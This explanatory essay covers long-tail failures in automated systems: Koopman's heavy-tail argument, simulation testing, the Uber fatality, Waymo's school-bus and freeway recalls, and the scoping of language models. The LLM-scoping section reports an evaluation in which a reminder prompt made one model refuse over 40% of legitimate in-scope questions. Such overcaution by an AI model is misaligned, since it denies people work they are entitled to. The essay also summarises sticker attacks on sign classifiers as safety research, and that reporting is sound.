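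### Ten kinds of failure or ten thousand

Two cars can fail equally often and still differ greatly in how much patching helps. Suppose both fail once every 10,000 miles. In one car, ten kinds of failure account for 90% of failures. The other has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The table shows the average distance between failures if each patch removes one kind, starting with the most common.

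| Patches | Ten kinds cause 90% of failures | 10,000 equally rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 10 | 100,000 miles | 10,010 miles |
| 1,000 | 100,000 miles or more | 11,111 miles |

The car with 10,000 kinds of failure would need 9,000 patches to reach 100,000 miles between failures, and its developers would have to drive about 230 million miles to see 9,000 kinds.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has long warned that real driving may resemble the right-hand column. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk for NASA, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and whose developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times in the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the test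 reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The developers would see about 1,000 surprises in either case, so the total would not help them tell which situation they were in. The Good–Turing estimate would help, because it would be close to 0% with 100 kinds and about 99% with 100,000.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Early progress would be a poor guide to later progress, because the most common failures appear first. A car that starts out like the one in the left-hand column may come to resemble the other once its ten common failures are fixed.

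In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman adds that a situation can be surprising even when everything in it is ordinary. A car may have seen plenty of stop signs, poles and pedestrians, but what it should do depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". A list of only 100 ordinary things allows 161,700 combinations of three.

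But a huge number of situations need not mean a huge number of separate failures. Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each patch fixes one kind of failure. If each patch also fixed nine related kinds, 1,000 patches would remove all 10,000. A car that had learned to recognise when a person is controlling traffic could handle many combinations of signs, poles and people that it had never seen. The length of the tail therefore depends on what the car has learned as well as on the road. Koopman treats the heavy tail as a hypothesis, and the heading of the relevant slide in his 2018 talk ends with a question mark. He also accepts that developers need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, though he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

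Some evidence suggests that driving situations are very unevenly distributed. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of driving, about 1,104 hours, into classes according to features such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing. The three most common classes each appeared about 11,000 times, yet the data contained only 48% of the relevant classes. Under a simpler scheme that considered only pedestrians, the same data contained more than 90% of the relevant classes. The drives were artificial, generated for the study, and the classes describe situations, not failures. The results therefore show that even artificial traffic can have a long tail of rare situations, but not whether a good driving system fails in thousands of unrelated ways. A developer could help answer that question by publishing how many kinds of failure one version of its software had, and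 how many of them occurred only once.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when no part of the car is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a person for a road sign. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

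| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car misses pedestrians in heavy rain | Tests show that the car stops for pedestrians in daylight |
| Unknown | The car would miss a person in a bear costume, but nobody has tried | The car would stop for a person on stilts, but nobody has tried |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the goal is to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Testing turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and changes to the car make known hazardous scenarios safe. Retraining can also make a safe scenario hazardous without the developers knowing. If a new version no longer stops for pedestrians in daylight, the developers' records will still list that scenario as safe until someone tests it again.

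Since nobody can show that the unknown hazardous set is empty, the standard requires evidence that its risk is acceptable "with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard's worked example is an automatic emergency brake, which must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is the acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance that a brake no better than the limit passes, the zero-failure bound gives a required test distance of −ln(α)/A without a false alarm. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard sets no minimum level of confidence, and that its own example uses only about two-thirds. Requiring 99% confidence would make the test more than four times as long.

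A heavy tail could make this standard hard to meet. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough to release.

Developers could try to cover every category of scenario instead of waiting for failures. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats scenarios as balls drawn from an urn and calculates how many draws it takes to see every category. By the same 3/r rule, it takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a category that accounts for 1 in 100,000 scenarios. But someone has to choose a probability for categories that nobody has observed. According to the paper, a method based on predefined tags also cannot detect a scenario that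 the tags don't describe.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can stage a near-collision every few seconds, so a program can look for rare failures without waiting for them to happen on the road. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested two driving systems this way in *SimFusion* (2026). In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The search started with 20 random versions of the scenario. For three hours, it repeatedly favoured the versions that came closest to a failure, then combined and altered their settings to make new versions.

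Detailed simulators model the car's sensors and physics but are slow, while simple ones leave much of this out. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when both kinds would agree on whether the car fails, and used the simple simulator only in those cases. On average, this search found 2.1 times as many failures as one that used only the detailed simulator, and all of these failures were confirmed in the detailed simulator. The comparison leaves out the time spent collecting the classifier's training data (7.4 hours for one of the driving systems), but developers can reuse the classifier in later searches.

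The simulators often disagreed. Their pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly on uneventful drives. Only 1.7% of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. In a scenario where another car cuts in, 3,675 tests chosen using the simple simulator alone produced no confirmed failures, while the detailed simulator found about 129 in each run of the search. Even the combined method missed some failures. In a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for a lane-change scenario. A system can therefore pass a long series of simulated tests only because the simulator leaves out whatever causes the failures. The detailed simulator may also leave out causes of failure on real roads, which this experiment did not test.

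The search is also limited to the settings its designers provide. The pedestrian scenario has three: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. A longer search will find other dangerous combinations of these three numbers, but it cannot test a pedestrian who turns back halfway. In his talk, Koopman likewise objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

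*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection by simulating continuous traffic in which hazards can combine. In one simulated drive, another car cut in front of the test car, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. Nobody had to script that sequence. But each basic hazard still needs a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and at least 5 metres per second slower.

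*TeraSim* can also estimate a crash rate, because it makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for the change. If the simulator makes a certain kind of cut-in 100 times as frequent as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. In about 6,000 test drives, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed at a rate equivalent to once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so this rate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect something. Without a crash rate for the same software on real roads, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the simulator. Neither the correction nor more test drives can account for hazards missing from the simulator, such as horses.

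Newer simulators learn from recordings how traffic looks and moves, so they may produce scenes that nobody specified, but they can also produce impossible ones. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes that testing in such a simulator stop when recent runs have added little new coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and simulator errors have spoiled only a small share of runs. This rule is more informative than a fixed number of runs, but it can only show that the search has stopped finding new failures in that simulator. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the danger as the "pesticide paradox". When engineers fix bugs until a system passes a set of tests, they remove the bugs those tests can find, but the system may still have others that differ only slightly.

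Real driving is still the best check on what a simulator leaves out. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving, including simulation, and found none that could replace it completely. Developers could try to reproduce each new failure found on the road, using the version of the simulator that existed before the failure. If they could not reproduce 30 out of 100, simulated tests could not reveal roughly 30% of the failures the car still has, no matter how many tests the car passed.

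## Self-driving cars: failures, fixes and recurrences

Recall filings, crash investigations and cameras on school buses give at least a partial record of what happens on real roads after a company announces a fix, which a simulator cannot provide. They also help to locate the fault, which matters because a driving system has to recognise what is around it, predict what each object will do and choose its own path. Fixing how it does one of these tasks may not improve the others.

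### Altered road signs

Early attacks on driving systems targeted recognition. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, causing a classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so the researchers searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of the sign and that a printer could reproduce. The classifier misclassified the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

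The researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and no car used its output. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried such attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but often failed on other systems. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than expected from earlier research.

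One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool it in every frame. If stickers work in 84.8% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of fooling 20 in a row is under 4%. Successive frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but the success rate per frame still overstates the danger. Memory instead helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough.

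### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Most failures on the road do not involve an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

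| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object by turns | Stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stay still, partly in the car's way |
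| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Her positions over a few seconds would have shown that she was walking across the road.

Even the right label would have solved only part of the problem. The software was designed to predict that pedestrians would cross the road only near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one. If it had steadily identified her as a pedestrian, it could have projected her path from her movement so far, but it still would not have taken into account that she was trying to cross.

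The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by a second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would, by a rough calculation, have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, and starting a quarter of a second earlier would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB said the immediate cause was that the safety operator had been looking at her phone and not paying attention, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

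Uber later changed the software and replayed the recorded sensor data. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg about 4.5 seconds before impact and braked soon afterwards. In this replay, the repair worked on the case that prompted it. More pictures of pedestrians might have improved the labels, but they would not have removed the assumption about crosswalks, because someone had to notice it first.

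### Waymo and school buses

The rule against passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing is about as clear as a traffic rule can be, and the lights show drivers when it applies. Other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) figures cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

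In September 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then went past the folding stop sign on the side of the bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October.

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which NHTSA published. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

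Waymo says the cars already had this feature, but that it caused the behaviour only after the new release. If so, this was a negative flip, in which an update breaks something that had worked. A change to prediction had altered the car's choice of path and brought two reasonable rules into conflict, one about keeping out of the way and one about staying put.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often. They wrote a fix, which reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying still for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

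These 12 citations do not account for every incident in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA about 19 incidents the district had documented. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the other seven incidents either had another cause or never led to a citation.

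The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

In early December, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said it was collecting data on various light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers were also worried about recognising the lights, a problem absent from the recall filing. The tests could cover a variety of lights but much less variety in traffic and road layout. More violations followed, bringing the district's total to 24 by mid-January.

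The district's figures allow a rough comparison over time. The number of school weeks is an estimate that leaves out holidays.

| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 20 November | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Some cars in the middle row may still have had the old software, because the fix did not reach the last cars until 17 November. The five violations in the last row are compatible both with a fix that changed nothing (about six expected) and with one that halved the rate (about three expected).

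### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, documents one of the later violations unusually well. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

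This failure differed from the one in the recall filing, in which the car's software had determined that the car was in the way. Here the software was uncertain what the sensors were detecting and sent a query to a remote worker, who answered it wrongly. The November fix, as Waymo described it, does not address this kind of mistake. Waymo has not said whether it trains on remote workers' answers. If it does, someone has to catch an answer like this one first, or the car would learn from a false label.

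Five other passenger vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A driving system that learned from how people usually behave around school buses could therefore pick up bad habits as well as good ones.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether the fix had been adequate. The agency told reporters that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, which quotes the agency's filing.

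The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period since then has been much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 school weeks. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8.

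Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, a claim also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can also pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, especially in a city where the buses have no cameras. The first illegal pass that Waymo traced to the August release drew no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

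### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following year its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that were closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added measures to avoid closures |
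| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
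| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes, 26E086 |

This account of events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo gives two causes. Some cars did not recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause closely resembles the school-bus fault, in which cars prioritised keeping out of the way over staying stopped. Training on more pictures of cones would help with recognition but would not by itself change which hazard the cars prioritise.

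The June update addressed both causes and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down can reduce the harm even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The update did not prevent the autumn incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents up to 6 November. A software update that day was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Rivers reports that none of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

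These counts overstate the number of distinct situations the cars mishandled. The 13 events in the June filing occurred on only three dates, and three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. The usual formula for test miles assumes that failures are independent, but a single unfamiliar arrangement of cones can cause seven failures in a day, or go undetected for millions of miles if no car encounters it.

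Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident cited by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, from 6 November. Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a Waymo tried to get past them until an officer swerved in front of it. This sort of closure moves along the road and needs no cones. A human driver would understand both cones and police cars as an order to keep out. It isn't clear that Waymo's software represents that shared meaning, and if it doesn't, training on cones would help little with police cars.

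The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the department lifts the ban. Waymo has stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. Stopping these trips is the interim remedy for recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 cars, and it prevents the failure by keeping the cars away from the places where it happens.

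### What Waymo changed

Waymo has not said how much of each fix was new training data. "Improve the recognition of freeway construction zones" could mean retraining a network on the spring incidents, writing a rule, lowering a threshold or adding closures to a map. The change in priorities for school buses could likewise be a code change or the result of more training. The recurrences are therefore evidence about how well Waymo repairs its cars, and only indirectly about training on counterexamples.

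The recurrences may also have different causes. The mistake on 12 January differed from the fault in the recall filing, although a bus camera would record both as the same violation. If most of the later violations were of new kinds, the November fix may have worked as Waymo intended but covered too few of the ways a car can pass a bus. If they were of the old kind, the fix itself was faulty. NHTSA's query is supposed to determine the causes, which would be much better evidence about the fix than the number of incidents.

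Incidents would also have increased because Waymo's cars were driving more, even if the failure rate per mile had not changed. The cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025. They had driven more than 100 million miles in total by July of that year and more than 270 million by the end of June 2026, an average of over three million miles a week between those dates.

The count also depends on cameras. Austin can document violations because every bus has cameras and the district reviews the footage. A city without them might have just as many violations but hardly any records, so a comparison between cities could mostly reflect which buses have cameras.

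### The dispute between Koopman and Waymo

The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks Waymo should not have been driving near stopped school buses while the problem persisted. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that a robotaxi must be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each situation, and that a good record elsewhere does not excuse failure in a clear-cut case.

Koopman also doubts Waymo's explanation. In the recall filing, Waymo describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off, but Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. A district official also told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus. These accounts are good evidence of at least one further fault. Koopman suspects a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one large network handles most of the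 processing from sensors to steering, but he acknowledges that this is speculation. Waymo mentions only a change to prediction in its filing.

His numerical comparison with human drivers is weaker. He divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, and estimates the figure for human drivers at about 1%. But two million miles a week across the 3,067 recalled cars is about 650 miles each, roughly three times what a typical American car covers, so the gap per mile would be about fourfold. Even that figure is uncertain, because the school district's count of about 7,000 violations by other vehicles may cover a longer period than Waymo's 24, which would make human drivers look worse than they are. The right comparison would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

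Koopman also argues that human drivers are easier to train, because about 98% of drivers ticketed in Austin did not get a second ticket. This figure cannot show that they learned anything. If 7,000 tickets were distributed at random among 700,000 cars, more than 99% of the ticketed cars would get only one, even if no driver changed their behaviour. The district has better evidence, since violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after it installed the cameras.

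In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman extended his criticism to flooded roads and construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Koopman writes that in all three cases the company kept operating after a quick fix and then had further incidents, and he asks why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work. The October and November incidents make his question harder to answer, because they followed a recall that gave every car new software, a more thorough repair than the measures he was criticising.

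Three failed fixes are not enough to estimate how often Waymo's fixes fail, because successful ones rarely make the news. The fix in Waymo's other November recall may have worked, but it is too early to know. Before that recall, a car had followed an officer's directions at a junction and then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. To calculate a success rate, regulators would need a list of all the company's safety fixes, including those that never led to a recall.

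Waymo's main reply is its overall safety record. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It describes its recalls as a normal part of testing and improving its technology.

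Waymo's cars have driven far enough to support a claim about injuries. Their distance exceeds the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to show an injury rate 20% below the human one, and Waymo claims a rate 82% below it. The comparison depends on how well Waymo matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads, but a small mismatch would not explain a gap that large.

### How a low average can include a recurring failure

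Waymo's record and Koopman's criticism can both be correct. A car's overall crash rate R is an average over all the situations it meets,

R = Σ wₛ · rₛ

where wₛ is the share of miles driven in situation s and rₛ is the crash rate there. If a situation is rare, the car can do very badly in it with almost no effect on R.

Suppose human drivers average 100 injury crashes over some distance, 0.1 of them near a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars average 18 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous near school buses as human drivers are, 0.1 of their 18 crashes would happen there. If they were ten times as dangerous there, it would be 1, and their total would be 18.9. The headline figure would change from 82% fewer crashes to 81%, a difference too small to notice.

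Most violations do not enter the crash statistics because no one gets hurt. Deaths near school buses are so rare that even a very dangerous car could go a long time without causing one. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so the 36 deaths in ten years come to about 1.2 per trillion miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would lead to about 0.0003 deaths. A fleet a hundred times as dangerous near school buses would be expected to cause only 0.03, so it would most likely cause none. Waymo can truthfully report that no child has been hurt in the school-bus incidents, but this is almost no evidence that its cars are safe around school buses.

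Most reductions in average injuries per mile come from common situations, so a company that wants to lower that figure will gain more from slightly better driving at ordinary junctions than from perfect driving around stopped school buses. Focusing on common situations is a sensible way to save lives, but it can leave a rare and obvious fault unfixed for months. The risk from that fault falls on particular people, such as children who take the bus or people who repair roads at night, who may get little of the benefit.

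The average also covers many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this was a reason for caution. Waymo says the school-bus fault, for example, first appeared in a release from August 2025, after the company had already driven 100 million miles, so none of those miles could have revealed it.

A better measure for a known fault would be the number of violations per encounter. Waymo's cars already record what they encounter on the road, so the company could count stopped school buses and closed lanes as well as crashes. By the 3/r rule, a software version that encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation would very probably have a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. Each new version would need its own reported rate, because even a change to prediction, like the one in August 2025, can affect how the cars behave around buses.

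## Limiting behaviour without listing every failure

When Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways, it prevented a kind of failure that its software updates had not fixed. Designers can also set limits before anything goes wrong, by specifying where a system may operate, what it may do, or how sure it must be before it acts. These limits can prevent failures nobody has thought of, but only if those failures would occur outside the limits and the system can detect when it has reached one.

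### Approved roads and conditions

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, includes weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features in these conditions. A developer might approve a car for the mapped streets of one city at up to 45 mph, except in snow. When the approved conditions end, the car should hand over to a driver or stop safely.

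A car can easily check its own speed and position, but other conditions are harder to check. Excluding construction zones from the domain works only if the car can recognise them, and some of the Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes had not recognised the construction zone. Conditions can also change during a trip. If fog forms while the car is on a long bridge, there may be nowhere safe to stop, so the car has to leave the road while it can still see well enough to drive.

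The domain describes the conditions a car may drive in, but it doesn't list everything that can happen in them. A person in a bear costume can step into an approved street in approved weather. A small domain should have fewer such surprises, and test miles there are more informative because they resemble the trips the car will make. But a small domain also makes the car less useful. If a typical trip uses 20 stretches of road and a company excludes 5% of all stretches at random, only 36% of trips avoid every excluded stretch (0.95^20), although detours would make some of the other trips possible.

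### Concepts that stay close to approved examples

A conservative concept applies the same idea to a system's goal. It is a fairly simple rule that admits as little as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four accepted numbers is the narrowest, but it is useless because it admits nothing new.

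The aim is to learn more from good examples and depend less on bad ones. If a system has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, a negative example containing botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin. But the good examples are all free of poison, so a narrow rule based on them might exclude even poisons that nobody mentioned.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make tiny ones because they are cheap. If its concept is too narrow, it may make none, because no new screwdriver exactly matches an old one. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adversarial training solves this, since people would have to label many strange objects correctly and the network would still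 have other adversarial examples. One definition they suggest would count only unambiguous cases as screwdrivers.

In the pavement robot's ten original examples, before anyone added the running dog, many straight lines separate the people from the litter. Under this definition, the cautious robot drives on only if all of those lines put the object on the "go" side.

| Object ahead | (h, s) | Right answer | Robot patched with the dog | Cautious robot |
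|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog | (3, 9) | stop | stop | stop |
| Larger dog, running | (4, 8) | stop | stop | stop |
| Person sitting still | (5.5, 0) | stop | go | stop |
| Cat, running | (1, 9) | stop | go | go |
| Tall piece of litter | (4.5, 3) | go | go | stop |

The cautious robot stops for both dogs and the sitting person without having seen any counterexamples, but it also stops for some litter. It still drives at the cat, because every straight line that fits the examples puts the cat on the same side as the litter. The candidate rules can all agree and still be wrong if the right rule is not among them.

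A system can also be conservative about its plans. Arbital recommends that AI systems choose from approved kinds of strategy, rather than from every conceivable strategy that isn't on a blacklist. If the designers of the route-planning robot had approved only the towpath and the two pavements, they would have needed no bans. When the robot gained access to lifts and automatic doors, it would have stayed on the towpath until someone approved the covered footbridge, which is one minute faster.

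But someone has to decide which new routes count as similar to the approved ones. If the test is whether people walk there, the station concourse passes. A planner that searches hard will also tend to find any odd cases the concept still allows, and Arbital acknowledges that even a narrow concept may include dangerous cases. Arbital suggests that the system flag unusual steps in a plan for a person to check. The person then has to recognise a bad step, which is easier when the step is a route through a hospital corridor than when it is one of a thousand steps in a plan.

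### Language models with a stated purpose

In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Casper (2023) argues for limiting what language models can do, mainly because a model cannot misuse an ability it lacks, even in a way that nobody foresaw. He distinguishes passive scoping, which leaves a model with only the abilities its job requires (a whitelist), from active scoping, which removes particular abilities (a blacklist).

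Most developers instead set the scope with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this approach with 21 roles, such as an assistant that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour. The researchers asked in-scope questions and factual exam questions on unrelated subjects, some rewritten to look like part of the job. In some tests, they followed each question with a reminder to focus on the system prompt.

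| Model | In-scope questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) with reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |

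The reminder had almost no downside for Llama, but it made Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of the questions it was supposed to answer. The downside of a stricter scope therefore depends heavily on the model. One slip can also lead to more. After Llama, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on further ones fell from 69% to 3%. These models are all more than a year old, and the best of them already did well, so current models may keep to a simple role more reliably.

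Developers can also train a model to stay in scope, but this again requires counterexamples. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained a small model to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and to refuse mathematics and programming. It refused 95% of new mathematics and programming requests but only 28% of requests from two categories absent from its training. A probe, a separate classifier that reads the model's activations, refused 91% of requests from those unseen categories, but also 19% of requests it should have accepted. In other experiments, ordinary refusal training worked best when its examples covered many different kinds of request. The developers had to specify only a few permitted tasks, but the model needed varied examples of other requests to learn the limits of those tasks.

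Removing knowledge is more thorough but harder. Developers who filter the training data have to find nearly every document that could teach the unwanted ability, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may still work out the missing knowledge by combining harmless facts. Some abilities also have protective uses. One reader of Casper's post pointed out that a model should be able to recognise manipulation even if it never manipulates anyone.

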